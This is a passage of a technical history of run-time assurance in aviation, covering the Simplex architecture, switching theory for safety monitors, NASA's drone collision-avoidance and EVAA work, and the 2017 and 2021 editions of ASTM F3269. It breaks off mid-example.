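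| Data | Navigation data and a terrain map, with integrity checks | Three units, compared with one another | One sensor |
| Extent of each intervention | Until the aircraft is clear of terrain | Less than 2 seconds in the first pitch-down | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement |
| Repetition | Whenever the predicted path meets terrain again | Once, 2 minutes 41 seconds later | No limit on the number of activations |
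| What pilots knew | Briefings, training and chevrons | No warning of a flight control problem | Not told about MCAS before the Lion Air crash |
| Override | A harder pull or the paddle | No effect for about 2 seconds | Trim switches for a few seconds, or the cutout switches |

Input from more sensors would have helped the Lion Air crew, since the aircraft's second sensor was working properly. But the A330 had three and still pitched down, because its computers combined the sensor readings in a flawed way. Extra sensors protect an aircraft only if the software reliably recognises the bad one. The 2021 edition of F3269 gives this job to the input manager.

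When their data is doubtful, all three systems leave the pilot in control. Auto GCAS goes into standby, the A330 can drop its protections, and the revised MCAS stays inactive. This works because a competent pilot is normally flying the aircraft. The same response would be much less reassuring if the complex function were an autopilot that nobody had been able to certify.

The two overrides on the 737 MAX show that pilots must be able to stop an intervention in the time available. The trim switches were easy to reach but stopped MCAS only temporarily. The cutout switches stopped it completely, but a pilot had to identify the problem before using them and trim the aircraft by hand afterwards. An F-16 pilot can use the paddle without diagnosing the problem. Even so, a false pull-up in close formation could cause a collision before the pilot had time to react.

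A fallback that can take control is therefore itself a hazard, as the developers of Auto GCAS recognised when they made doing no harm their first priority. Engineers need to count the accidents it might cause as well as those it prevents. If a fallback prevents one fatal crash in every ten million flight hours, but its false activations cause one just as often, it has made flying no safer.

These two cases cannot show how often a system built to F3269 would intervene wrongly, because neither airliner system was run-time assurance as that standard later defined it. The A330's protection was part of a flight control system that Airbus had certified as a whole, and MCAS was meant to shape how the aircraft handled. Neither was a fallback for a pilot or software that lacked assurance. The Lion Air accident also involved poor maintenance and missing information, which a better monitor might not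 have overcome.

Qantas 72 is still directly relevant to the trusted parts of such a system, which need the same kind of design-time assurance that Airbus used in developing the A330's flight controls in 1991 and 1992. Airbus engineers carried out peer reviews, a system safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of these revealed that two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could defeat the filter.

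## The Simplex architecture and the theory of safe switching, 1998 to 2021

While test pilots worked out when software should take control of a fighter, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University were studying a similar problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had developed a better manufacturing process. The line manager did not want to install it because the last attempt to change the control software had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The Simplex architecture lets engineers replace such software while the machinery keeps running, even if the new version contains errors.

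In conventional redundancy, a critical system often runs copies of one program on three computers and uses the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, because every copy has the same bug. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". Upgrading one computer has no effect because the other two outvote it, but if engineers upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

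Simplex allows controllers to give different outputs, as long as each keeps the machine within its limits. Sha and colleagues compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which work differently from cabin pressurisation but also keep passengers alive. An upgraded controller first runs alongside the old one without controlling anything, and takes over once its output has settled. A safety controller stands by in case the new software malfunctions.

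The team demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that software keeps balanced upright. They invited audiences to rewrite the controller while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) then examined the control theory and applied the architecture to a plasma process for making semiconductors.

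### A simple controller behind a complex one

Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, addressed the broader problem of making increasingly complex software reliable. Many engineers believed that diversity helped, for example when several teams wrote different versions of a program and the output was chosen by vote. Sha questioned this belief and examined how reliability depends on complexity and development resources.

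Splitting a budget among three programs that vote by majority can produce a less reliable system than spending it all on one. As a rough calculation, if a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to the effort spent on it, a program that has a 90 per cent chance of completing a mission when built with the whole budget has a 73 per cent chance when built with a third of it. Three such programs voting by majority succeed 82 per cent of the time if they fail independently. Voting is more reliable if the single program starts at 99 per cent, but only if the failures really are independent. Teams that work from the same specification may all repeat its mistakes.

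Sha instead proposed combining two controllers, a high-performance one that is too complex to verify fully and a less capable, high-assurance one that is simple enough to verify. In run-time assurance, these are called the complex function and the recovery function.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with a program that sorts a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the items. It can rearrange them but cannot add, delete or alter any. A small verified program then checks that they are in order. If the fast program's answer is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

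Flight software usually has no such test for a correct command, but it can predict where a command will take the aircraft and check whether the simple controller could still recover from there. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others without proof that they are correct.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its secondary flight control software is based on control laws that Boeing had used on the 747 for over 25 years, while its normal software is newer and much more complex. The normal software should therefore keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary software can handle. Boeing had to certify both, so the example shows how to protect against hidden errors more than how to avoid certification.

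### Safe states and recoverable states

A system's state is the set of numbers needed to predict its motion, such as position and speed. The safe set, *S*, contains every state that violates no limit. For a vehicle approaching a wall, *S* includes every speed at every distance greater than zero.

The recoverable set, *R*, contains the states from which the fallback alone can keep the system safe for ever:

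*R* = {*x* in *S* : φ(*t*; *x*) is in *S* for every *t* ≥ 0}

Here φ(*t*; *x*) is the state the system reaches if it starts at *x* and the fallback controls it for time *t*. Hobbs and colleagues instead call *S* the "constraint set" and *R* the "safe set".

For a vehicle that can brake at a rate *b*, the recoverable states are those in which the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the speed. Better brakes enlarge the recoverable set *R* without changing *S*. The viability kernel is the largest recoverable set that any fallback could achieve.

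The fallback can never take the system out of *R*, because if its path from one state stays safe forever, so does its path from every later state along the way. The complex function can take the system out of *R* without breaking any limit, as in the earlier example of the car two feet from a wall.

### Switching one step early

A digital monitor decides at intervals, and between decisions the complex function may do anything the actuators allow. The monitor can leave that function in control for another step only if every command it could give would keep the system in *S* during the step and in *R* at the end. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the fallback.

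This rule keeps a system that starts in *R* safe indefinitely. If the monitor lets the complex function run for another step, the system ends that step in *R*. If the monitor switches, the fallback keeps the system in *R*. The same argument then applies to the next step, whatever commands the complex function issues.

Consider a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The monitor decides every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the complex function might accelerate at 4 m/s². In the worst case:

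- the vehicle covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 2.02 metres during the step
- its speed rises to 20.4 m/s, from which it needs 20.4²/(2 × 4) = 52.02 metres to stop

The monitor must therefore switch at about 54 metres from the wall. The wall is the predefined bound, and 54 metres is the trigger threshold at this speed. At 50 metres the vehicle could still just stop, but if the monitor allowed another step there, the vehicle could accelerate and then hit the wall at 5.7 m/s despite full braking.

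When maximum acceleration and braking are both *a*, and each step lasts *T*, the threshold is *v*²/2*a* + 2*vT* + *aT*². A slower monitor has to act much earlier, because the threshold rises to 71 metres with a half-second step and to 94 metres with a one-second step.

A monitor that checks each command before it is executed does not have to assume the worst possible command. Hobbs and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicts the state after the proposed command and accepts the command only if that state is recoverable. If the complex function commands a coast, the monitor can allow it down to 52 metres. This approach interferes less, but the monitor has to receive the command before the actuators do.

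The monitor must also determine when to return control. Suppose it switches at 54.00 metres. After one step of braking, lasting a tenth of a second, the vehicle is travelling at 19.6 m/s with 52.02 metres left, just above the threshold of 51.98 metres for its new speed. A monitor that released control as soon as possible would do so at this point and might have to take it back at the next step. Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid switching can wear out actuators. A "latched" monitor avoids it by waiting for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of terrain.

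All these distances depend on the brakes performing as expected. If the brakes were 10 per cent weaker, a vehicle that accelerated for one last step at 54 metres would hit the wall at about 6.5 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out more generally in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. They developed a version for software and physical failures that occur together.

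### The ellipsoid for linear systems

An aircraft has many more state variables than the two in the braking example, and its recoverable set rarely has a simple formula. Simplex therefore uses a region that is easier to calculate and lies entirely inside the recoverable set. The usual method applies to linear systems, in which a fixed matrix *A* relates the state *x* to its rate of change while the fallback is in control: d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*. A linear model can be a good approximation of an aircraft near steady flight.

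The method requires a Lyapunov function, *V*, which is similar to the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is zero at the fallback's target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases while the fallback is in control, so if *V* starts at or below 1, it stays there. For a linear system, designers can use *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, with a matrix *P* that makes *V* positive and *A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* negative definite, so that *V* decreases. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more. If the whole ellipsoid fits inside the safe set, every state in it is recoverable.

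Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a position *x*₁ and a speed *x*₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback produces an acceleration of −*x*₁ − *x*₂, like a spring and a damper. Their Lyapunov function is:

*V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂²

Under the fallback, *V* changes at a rate of −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is negative everywhere except at the centre. The ellipse *V* = 1 reaches about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in speed, so it fits inside the limits.

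To decide whether to switch, the monitor predicts the next state, calculates *V* and compares it with 1. This takes only a few multiplications and additions, which makes the monitor easier to verify and fast enough for a modest flight computer.

But the ellipse covers only about 69 per cent of the square of safe states, and some states outside it are recoverable too. If the system is at rest at a position of 0.95, the fallback draws it back to the centre. Yet *V* is 1.08 there, so the monitor would take control unnecessarily, which in a fighter would be a nuisance activation.

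Designers can look for the largest ellipsoid by writing the conditions as linear matrix inequalities. With *Q* = *P*⁻¹, stability requires *AQ* + *QA*ᵀ to be negative definite. A limit of the form *a*ᵀ*x* ≤ 1 holds throughout the ellipsoid if *a*ᵀ*Qa* ≤ 1. Both conditions are linear in *Q*, so standard software can find the *Q* that gives the greatest volume. By 2000, Seto's group had used linear matrix inequalities to develop a fallback controller for landing an F-16 automatically.

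Researchers are still trying to enlarge these regions. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes fallbacks that stay safe over the largest possible region and recover by a deadline. A decreasing Lyapunov function guarantees that the system returns towards the centre, but the return may be slow without a further condition.

For a complicated system, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the current state, as Auto GCAS does with its roll and pull-up. No simulation can run for ever, so Hobbs and colleagues require the simulated path to end in a region already known to be permanently safe. For an aeroplane, this could be a circle it can fly repeatedly without hitting an obstacle. Simulation works better in a changing environment, but a longer prediction is more sensitive to errors. The software checks only selected points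 on the path, so it needs a margin to cover the gaps between them.

### Several fallbacks

In 2002, Barron Associates, a small research company, and Lockheed Martin took up a similar approach for advanced flight control and called it run-time assurance. Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues recount this history in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (2013). They found that autonomous vehicles still had no common framework for the method, and asked how engineers could calculate safe limits, check them during operation, guarantee the timing and use models to speed up development.

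One of their examples shows the value of having more than one fallback. Two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. One flies straight ahead, and the other can avoid it by turning left or right through a fixed angle. From some positions only the left turn works, from others only the right, and from some neither does. If *R*ₗ and *R*ᵣ are the recoverable sets for the two turns, a monitor that can choose either turn has *R*ₗ ∪ *R*ᵣ as its recoverable set. It can wait until the last workable turn is about to stop working, much as Trombetta's Learjet system waited until terrain blocked all its escape paths.

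When a system has several fallbacks, the choice between them becomes safety-critical. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a boundary it must stay within. If each danger has its own fallback, the one that avoids the ground may carry the aircraft over the boundary. A fallback designed for both dangers might provide a better escape, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

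Clark and colleagues also point out that exact recoverable sets are often impossible to calculate. No algorithm can always determine whether a system that mixes continuous motion with discrete changes of mode will reach a given region, even for a very simple class of systems whose variables change at two constant rates. Engineers therefore have to approximate, and the approximation must leave out some recoverable states rather than include any unrecoverable ones.

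Their study also treats timing as a safety problem. The monitor shares processors and data links with other software, so its designers need to know its longest possible running time. If the monitor in the braking example sometimes took half a second instead of a tenth, a threshold of 54 metres would be 17 metres too late.

### Nested control levels and the safety case

An autonomous aircraft makes decisions at several levels. A mission planner chooses tasks, a flight management system turns them into a route, guidance software steers the aircraft along the route, and inner-loop control software keeps it stable. John Schierman of Barron Associates led a three-year Air Force project on aircraft that had, at every level, software nobody could certify by conventional means. In *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, Schierman, DeVore and Richards proposed a separate monitor and fallback for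 each level. A level could have several fallbacks, including "transition controllers" to bring the aircraft back to conditions that an ordinary fallback could handle.

An aircraft can be unsafe even with separate protection at each level. A guidance fallback may command a sharp turn to avoid an obstacle while the inner-loop fallback is limiting turns to keep the aircraft stable. The obstacle monitor would then be relying on a manoeuvre the aircraft could no longer fly.

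Schierman and colleagues used assume-guarantee contracts to deal with such interactions. Each contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The inner loop, for example, guarantees stability and accurate response to guidance commands if it receives valid inputs and its own constraints hold. The next level guarantees that the aircraft will stay clear of obstacles and on its path, and this depends on the inner loop's guarantee. The monitors check the contracts during flight, so a broken assumption can trigger a switch before it undermines the levels above.

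The contracts also give engineers a structure for a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. They can verify each component against its contract and then check that the guarantees of one level satisfy the assumptions of the next. After replacing a component, they need to repeat the wider analysis only if its contract changes.

The upper levels were harder to fit into this scheme. In a talk also called *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, Schierman explains that an inner-loop contract might limit tracking error, while a mission-planning contract might need logical rules about the order of events. The project planned to analyse the two kinds together with a Rockwell Collins tool, but its 2014 poster left the mission planner's contract to be decided. The project's later report was still being cited in 2024, when *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance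 of Autonomous UAS*, by NASA's Slagel, White and colleagues, referred to it in describing Simplex.

### Black-Box Simplex

Classical Simplex requires engineers to prove the fallback safe before using it, which rules out neural networks and many other capable controllers. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the requirement with a design called Black-Box Simplex. The monitor treats both controllers as black boxes and checks each fallback plan during operation.

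At each decision step, the system does the following:

1. The complex function proposes its next command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan, a sequence of commands to follow after that command.
3. The monitor simulates the command and the plan together. It accepts them only if the whole path is safe and ends in a state from which the system can remain safe.
4. If the monitor accepts them, the system carries out the complex function's command and stores the plan. If not, it follows the plan stored at the previous step.

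In the braking example, suppose the vehicle is 60 metres from the wall and the complex function commands acceleration. The fallback proposes full braking afterwards. The monitor calculates that the vehicle would stop about 6 metres short of the wall, so it allows the acceleration and stores the braking plan. At the next step, a fault makes the fallback propose further acceleration instead. The monitor calculates that this new plan ends in a crash, so it rejects the plan and starts the stored one, and the vehicle stops safely even though both controllers called for acceleration.

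The safety proof again works one step at a time. The system must start with a safe plan, and at each step it either obtains a new plan that has passed the check or continues with the old one. A poor fallback can therefore cause unnecessary interventions, but it cannot cause a crash if the monitor's predictions are correct.

That condition means the monitor in Black-Box Simplex has to simulate an entire plan before the next decision is due, whereas a monitor that uses an ellipsoid only has to evaluate a short formula. Engineers must trust the simulation software, the model of the aircraft, and the test for a safe final state. To allow for gusts or sensor errors, the monitor has to check a range of possible paths, which takes more computing and makes it reject more plans.

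*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* includes a simulation of groups of F-16s that use neural networks to avoid one another. The networks sometimes proposed unsafe actions, but the run-time checks prevented collisions. This supports the claim that an unverified fallback can be part of a safe system. The simulation does not test how well the monitor's model predicts the flight of a real F-16, or how the system handles missing data. A real formation would also need a reliable data link or cautious assumptions about the other aircraft's movements, as did the combined collision avoidance system that AFRL demonstrated in 2017.

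## Uncrewed aircraft and the first edition of ASTM F3269, 2012 to 2020

After the F-16 flight tests ended in 2010, engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California adapted the collision avoidance software to a radio-controlled model aircraft called DROID (Dryden Remotely Operated Integrated Drone). The model flew at about 70 knots with a small Piccolo autopilot, and the software ran on a Motorola Droid X smartphone. According to sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You're Looking For?* (2011), the team wanted to show that the software would work on a hobby-grade aircraft as well as on a fighter, without adding weight. They could also test it cheaply and at low risk on the model before moving to a large drone such as NASA's Ikhana.

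The pilot sat in a van on the ground, so g-forces were no longer a danger, but the radio link could fail. When it did, Piccolo flew the aircraft in a circular holding pattern until contact returned. The aircraft stayed under control but could still hit a mountain if it was circling near one. On early flights the phone stayed on the ground and sent its commands over the link, so losing contact also removed the protection. The team later put the phone on the aircraft.

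### Three ways out

A phone of that time could not hold a detailed map of the world. Trombetta describes how NASA compressed the elevation data from 400 gigabytes to 170 megabytes, a factor of more than 2,000. The software stored the ground as sloping tiles rather than as a height for every point on a grid. One large tile could represent a stretch of the Great Plains, while mountains needed many small ones. The engineers chose the tiles to keep the error close to a set tolerance.

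The F-16's pull-up also needed replacing, because a model aircraft climbs slowly. NASA planned for a climb of 1,000 feet a minute at 60 knots, or about 9.5 degrees in still air. To clear a ridge 100 metres above it, the drone would have to start climbing about 600 metres away. A turn with 40 degrees of bank at that speed has a radius of about 115 metres, so the drone could fly much closer to the ridge before turning away.

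The software therefore predicted three escape maneuvers: a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. It did not intervene as long as at least one was clear of terrain. When all three were about to be blocked, it flew the one that had stayed clear longest. Trombetta calls this the "last man standing" approach and used it as the starting point for the Learjet tests.

Wind affects a slow aircraft much more than a fighter. A quarter turn at 60 knots takes about six seconds, during which a 15-knot wind blowing towards the ridge would carry the drone about 45 metres closer. NASA recommended including wind in the prediction once it exceeded 15 to 30 per cent of the aircraft's speed, or 9 to 18 knots for this drone. The software widened each predicted path with distance to allow for errors in position. The engineers found that, with this allowance, a simple model of the aircraft's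 motion was accurate enough.

The last two flights were in May 2012 near a dry lake northeast of Edwards Air Force Base. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports five successful recoveries as the drone approached mountains. The drone repeatedly lost contact with the ground station just as it needed to avoid the terrain, but the phone on board still started the recoveries close to the last possible moment. The team also flew five ridge crossings to compare the three escape maneuvers with a single one, and found that using three noticeably reduced nuisance activations.

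These results support the design but give little evidence of its reliability. Five successes in five attempts are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent. NASA's account also gives no count of nuisance activations. During the trials, the left actuator stopped responding because its wires had separated. A similar fault in flight could defeat all three recoveries.

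### Cheap autopilots for light aircraft

NASA next tried the software on a Cirrus SR22, a light aircraft, again using a mobile device. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* presents this version mainly as a warning system for pilots, with advice to turn as well as to climb. A warning was easier to offer because automatic recovery needs an autopilot, which many light aircraft lack.

Cost was a large part of the reason. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) put the price of fitting a basic autopilot to a Cessna 182 at $20,000 to $25,000, sometimes more than an old aircraft is worth. Part 23 of the US regulations covers most light aircraft. Loss of control caused more than 40 per cent of fatal accidents in these aircraft. An FAA safety committee estimated that installing autopilots in more than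 100,000 aircraft equipped for instrument flying would halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in cloud.

Much cheaper autopilots were already on sale for experimental aircraft, but their makers had not developed them to aviation's certification standards. Hook and colleagues, who included FAA and Air Force engineers, proposed pairing such an autopilot with a certified monitor. The monitor would check the autopilot's incoming sensor data and outgoing commands. If the commands were taking the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor would disconnect the autopilot and return control to the pilot. The pilot would then be the recovery function, which reverses the roles on the F-16.

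This choice is attractive because regulators already accept that a licensed pilot can fly the aircraft. But the autopilot would be most useful when the pilot is disoriented or distracted. If it fails in cloud, the monitor may return control to a pilot who can't tell which way is up. Hook and colleagues recognise that the pilot must be able to recover from the point where the autopilot fails, and suggest a parachute as an alternative.

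They also answer the objection that the method puts untested software in control. They point out that conventional certification does not test software exhaustively or prove that it has no errors, but raises confidence through a series of development steps and checks. The missing evidence still matters, however, and they want some evidence that the autopilot works under defined conditions.

### When monitors disagree

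An uncrewed aircraft must avoid other aircraft as well as the ground, stay inside permitted airspace, and find somewhere to land if its engine fails. NASA worked on these problems in the Traveler project from 2015 to 2017. It aimed to fly an autonomous aircraft outside restricted airspace, then to fly part of a mission without a radio link or safety pilot as backup.

The project produced the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a software framework in which each hazard has its own monitor. Skoog explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor covering all hazards would also become complex, and could be as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to bound. With separate monitors, engineers can test the one for terrain without also testing every combination of traffic, airspace and weather.

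The drawback of this separation is that monitors can request opposite manoeuvres. In Schierman's nested levels, each monitor protects a different layer of control, but EVAA's monitors all act through the same autopilot. One may request a left turn to avoid a hill while another requests a right turn to avoid an aircraft.

EVAA resolves such conflicts by comparing the consequences of denying each monitor control. Each monitor uses a common set of "rules of behaviour" to calculate this consequence as a number, and a component that NASA calls the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor with the highest number. The name is misleading because the value judgements are in the rules, not in this component. Skoog wanted a regulator or other authority to supply the rules.

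Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classes a mid-air collision as loss of life and a drone's collision with the ground as loss of property. If the rules gave these outcomes illustrative values of 100 and 10, a drone that had to choose between hitting a hill and hitting an aircraft carrying people would avoid the aircraft, even if it then hit the hill. The same values would be wrong for an F-16, because hitting the hill could kill the pilot.

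Ranking dangers by consequence alone can prioritise the wrong one when they are not equally likely. If a mid-air collision has a 1 per cent chance and a ground collision is certain, the expected losses in this example are 1 and 10, yet the ranking would still put avoiding the other aircraft first. The scheme works best if every monitor waits until its own danger is imminent. The scheme also makes the rules safety-critical, because a wrong value could send the aircraft into the greater danger.

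Flight tests of EVAA began in May 2017. In one demonstration, a small drone followed a route that conflicted with a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Control passed between the route-following software, the airspace monitor and ground collision avoidance. The test showed that separate monitors could share control of an aircraft in flight, but Skoog does not report how many runs the team made or how often the ranking failed.

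The work also contributed to further studies of how to divide a pilot's job. In *Initial considerations of a multi-layered run time assurance approach* (2018), Hook, Skoog and colleagues proposed a classification of the basic flight functions and subtasks that an uncrewed aircraft would need to automate. Skoog, Hook and Ryan set out an initial version of the risk-based ranking in a 2020 paper.

In the follow-on project, Resilient Autonomy, NASA chose a larger drone, the HQ-90, with a wingspan of nearly 15 feet. The Covid-19 lockdown then forced the team to replace flight tests with linked simulators, as *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) records. Simulators let engineers create many conflicts safely, but they don't test how well the monitors work with real sensors and in real gusts.

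### The 2017 standard

ASTM approved the first edition of F3269 on 1 September 2017. Its committee on uncrewed aircraft, F38, wrote the standard because companies wanted to fly drones, especially beyond the operator's sight, with software that was hard to certify by conventional methods. No accepted formal guidance existed for certifying such commercial drones. Drones were also a natural place to start because a recovery does not have to protect anyone on board.

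ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) gave manufacturers a way to present evidence to an aviation authority, though the authority still had to agree to the standard's use. ASTM expected the standard to become one acceptable means of compliance among others, and hoped it could eventually improve safety in light aircraft too.

The marked-up version of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) shows much of the original text as deletions. The original defines a complex function as software that may make a drone behave in ways that are hard to predict. The causes it lists include machine learning, imprecise sensors, gusts and sharing a processor between tasks.

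This definition is narrower than the idea of run-time assurance. It covers only software, so it excludes a human pilot, who is the complex function in Auto GCAS. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a simple autopilot that behaves predictably but lacks development records, the case that interested Hook and colleagues.

The standard also distinguishes between "pedigreed" and "non-pedigreed" components. A component is pedigreed if the manufacturer can produce enough evidence that it will operate within an acceptable level of risk, and non-pedigreed if the manufacturer does not or cannot produce that evidence. The acceptable risk depends on the operation, so a drone over empty desert may need less evidence than the same drone over a town.

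ASTM treats the complex function as having an unknown pedigree, so it cannot be the only means of controlling the aircraft. The safety monitor, switch and recovery function must all be pedigreed. They send their commands through a vehicle management system, which may include a certified autopilot and the controls that keep the aircraft stable. Every recovery depends on this system, but other standards set its requirements.

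A recovery can be temporary, as in Auto GCAS, which returns control to the pilot, or terminal, as with a parachute, which ends the flight. The standard permits terminal recoveries because the purpose of a recovery is to protect people, other aircraft and the environment, so it can succeed even if the operator loses the drone.

Six design tenets explain how ASTM intended manufacturers to use the method:

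1. Use run-time assurance when conventional certification would take more effort than is reasonably practicable.
2. Design, test and validate the complex function so that it performs as intended.
3. Keep the recovery commands as simple as practicable.
4. Treat repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly.
5. When there are several recoveries, rank them by the state of the aircraft, the likely outcomes and the time each one takes.
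6. Minimise false and nuisance activations, which reduce users' confidence and disrupt operations.

The tenet on repeated recoveries matters because no recovery is perfectly reliable. Suppose a recovery fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If the complex function needs a recovery once in 1,000 flight hours, the system will fail about once in a million hours. If it needs one every hour, the system will fail about once in 1,000 hours, even though the recovery is just as reliable.

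Repeated recoveries do not show where the fault lies, however. A drone may trigger several justified recoveries in rough terrain, as the reporter's F-16 did when it met a second peak. The monitor may also be wrong. Treating the repeated MCAS activations on Lion Air Flight 610 as evidence against the pilots, for example, would have blamed the wrong part of the system.

### From sensor to parachute

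The standard separates "hard limits", which the aircraft must never exceed, from "soft limits", which trigger the recovery. These correspond to predefined bounds and trigger thresholds. To set a threshold, the designer adds up four intervals:

recovery time = input delay + decision delay + recovery delay + recovery response

Input delay covers the sensors and the input manager. Decision delay covers the monitor and the switch. Recovery delay is the time before the recovery function begins to move the aircraft or deploy a device. ASTM calls the sum of these three delays the "response time". Recovery response is the remaining time until the recovery has ensured that the aircraft will not break a hard limit. It includes the aircraft's motion and, where a person performs the recovery, that person's reaction time.

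The intervals affect where a drone can fly. For example, a hypothetical multirotor drone loses power, and its recovery function releases a parachute.

| Interval | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Input delay | Sensors measure the fall and the input manager checks the data | 0.2 s |
| Decision delay | The monitor detects the danger and the switch selects the parachute | 0.1 s |
| Recovery delay | The release mechanism ejects the canopy | 0.2 s |
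| Recovery response | The canopy fills | 1.5 s |
| Recovery time | | 2.0 s |

If the drone was hovering, the distance it falls in this time is at most:

½*gt*² = ½ × 9.81 × 2.0² ≈ 20 metres

Air resistance and the opening canopy would reduce the fall. ASTM allows designers to add a safety buffer based on the risk of the operation. With a buffer of 10 metres, the parachute is usable only above about 30 metres. A drone that climbs at 3 metres per second spends 10 seconds below that height after take-off and needs some other protection there.

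A drone already descending at 5 metres per second would fall up to 10 metres further, which raises the minimum height to about 40 metres. Longer delays have an even larger effect because the drone speeds up as it falls. If the drone's input manager relied on a stored value for 1.2 seconds, as the computers did on Qantas Flight 72, recovery would take 3.2 seconds and the drone would fall about 50 metres. A designer who adds checks to prevent false activations must therefore start a real recovery at a greater height.

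Each hard limit also needs its own calculation. The 1.5 seconds in the table is enough if the limit is the speed at which the drone hits the ground. If the limit is the edge of a permitted area, the wind can still carry the drone across it after the canopy opens. From 100 metres up, a drone sinking at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second would land 160 metres downwind. The monitor would therefore have to act well before the drone reached the boundary.

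### Why ASTM revised the standard

NASA's use of the first edition showed where the standard needed to change. It allowed several recoveries, but its basic design had one monitor. EVAA had several monitors, which Hook and Skoog list as the first of four differences from the published design.

They also replaced the input manager with an "integrity manager", which checks individual inputs, the health of the software, and whether changes in the data agree with one another. They added a second switch so that the safety monitors could keep working when data became unreliable. Finally, they split the trusted controller in two. A coupler translates a monitor's request, such as a climbing turn, into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot. This makes EVAA easier to move between aircraft, but that autopilot must be trustworthy enough to fly every recovery.

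Another limitation of the 2017 text was its assumption that the monitor would check the state of the aircraft. Hook and colleagues had proposed also checking the autopilot's inputs and commands, which could reveal a fault before the aircraft's motion changed.

Nagarajan and colleagues report that feedback from industry and certification authorities prompted the revision. They do not list individual complaints, but the instructions to the revision group indicate what users needed. The group, led by George Wilber of Boeing, was to give more guidance on designing safety monitors, add more examples, and explain how the method differed from other system designs. The first edition had used ground collision avoidance as its example, which was of limited help to a company with an autopilot based on machine learning or a drone confined to a set area.

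The group was also to base the requirements on performance, so that manufacturers could meet them with different designs. In the parachute example, such a requirement could be that the drone must never hit the ground above a certain speed. The manufacturer could then check the sensor data in a separate input manager or inside the monitor, as long as it had evidence that the whole recovery worked in time.

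## The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269

ASTM approved the revised standard on 15 July 2021 and published it in November. The new edition has the usual definitions and requirements, followed by non-mandatory appendices with worked examples. It is 21 pages long, compared with nine for the first edition.

The 2021 edition was still current in mid-2026. ASTM (2026) included it, as F3269-21, in the May contents list for its volume of aviation standards, and a reseller was still offering it at the end of July.

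These are the main changes from the first edition:

| | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Uncrewed aircraft | Mainly uncrewed aircraft, but possibly crewed aircraft and ground systems |
| Complex function | Software whose effects are hard to predict | Any function without accepted evidence, whether software, hardware or a person |
| What the monitor observes | The state of the aircraft | The complex function's output, the switch's output, the behaviour of the larger system, or a combination |
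| Monitors | One in the basic design | One or more, with an arbitrator to settle conflicts |
| Coverage | Not a defined term | Defined by a formula that designers must apply |
| Term for trusted parts | "Pedigreed" | "Assured" |

The 2021 edition defines a complex function by missing evidence rather than by complexity, so the definition includes the simple autopilot without development records, whose status the 2017 wording left in doubt. The new edition also states that a person may act as the complex function or as a recovery function. The 2017 edition only implied that a person could be a recovery function, by counting human reaction time as part of the recovery time.

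The "larger system" is whatever contains the run-time assurance system and uses its output. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the revision group deliberately chose this broad term. The larger system may be a whole aircraft or an engine, and the complex function may be an algorithm that combines sensor readings without steering anything.

### From a height reading to a command

A hypothetical delivery drone illustrates how data moves through the architecture. Its autopilot is a commercial product with no aviation development records. The drone must stay below 120 metres, and its safety monitor starts a recovery at 110 metres. A pressure sensor measures the drone's height ten times a second.

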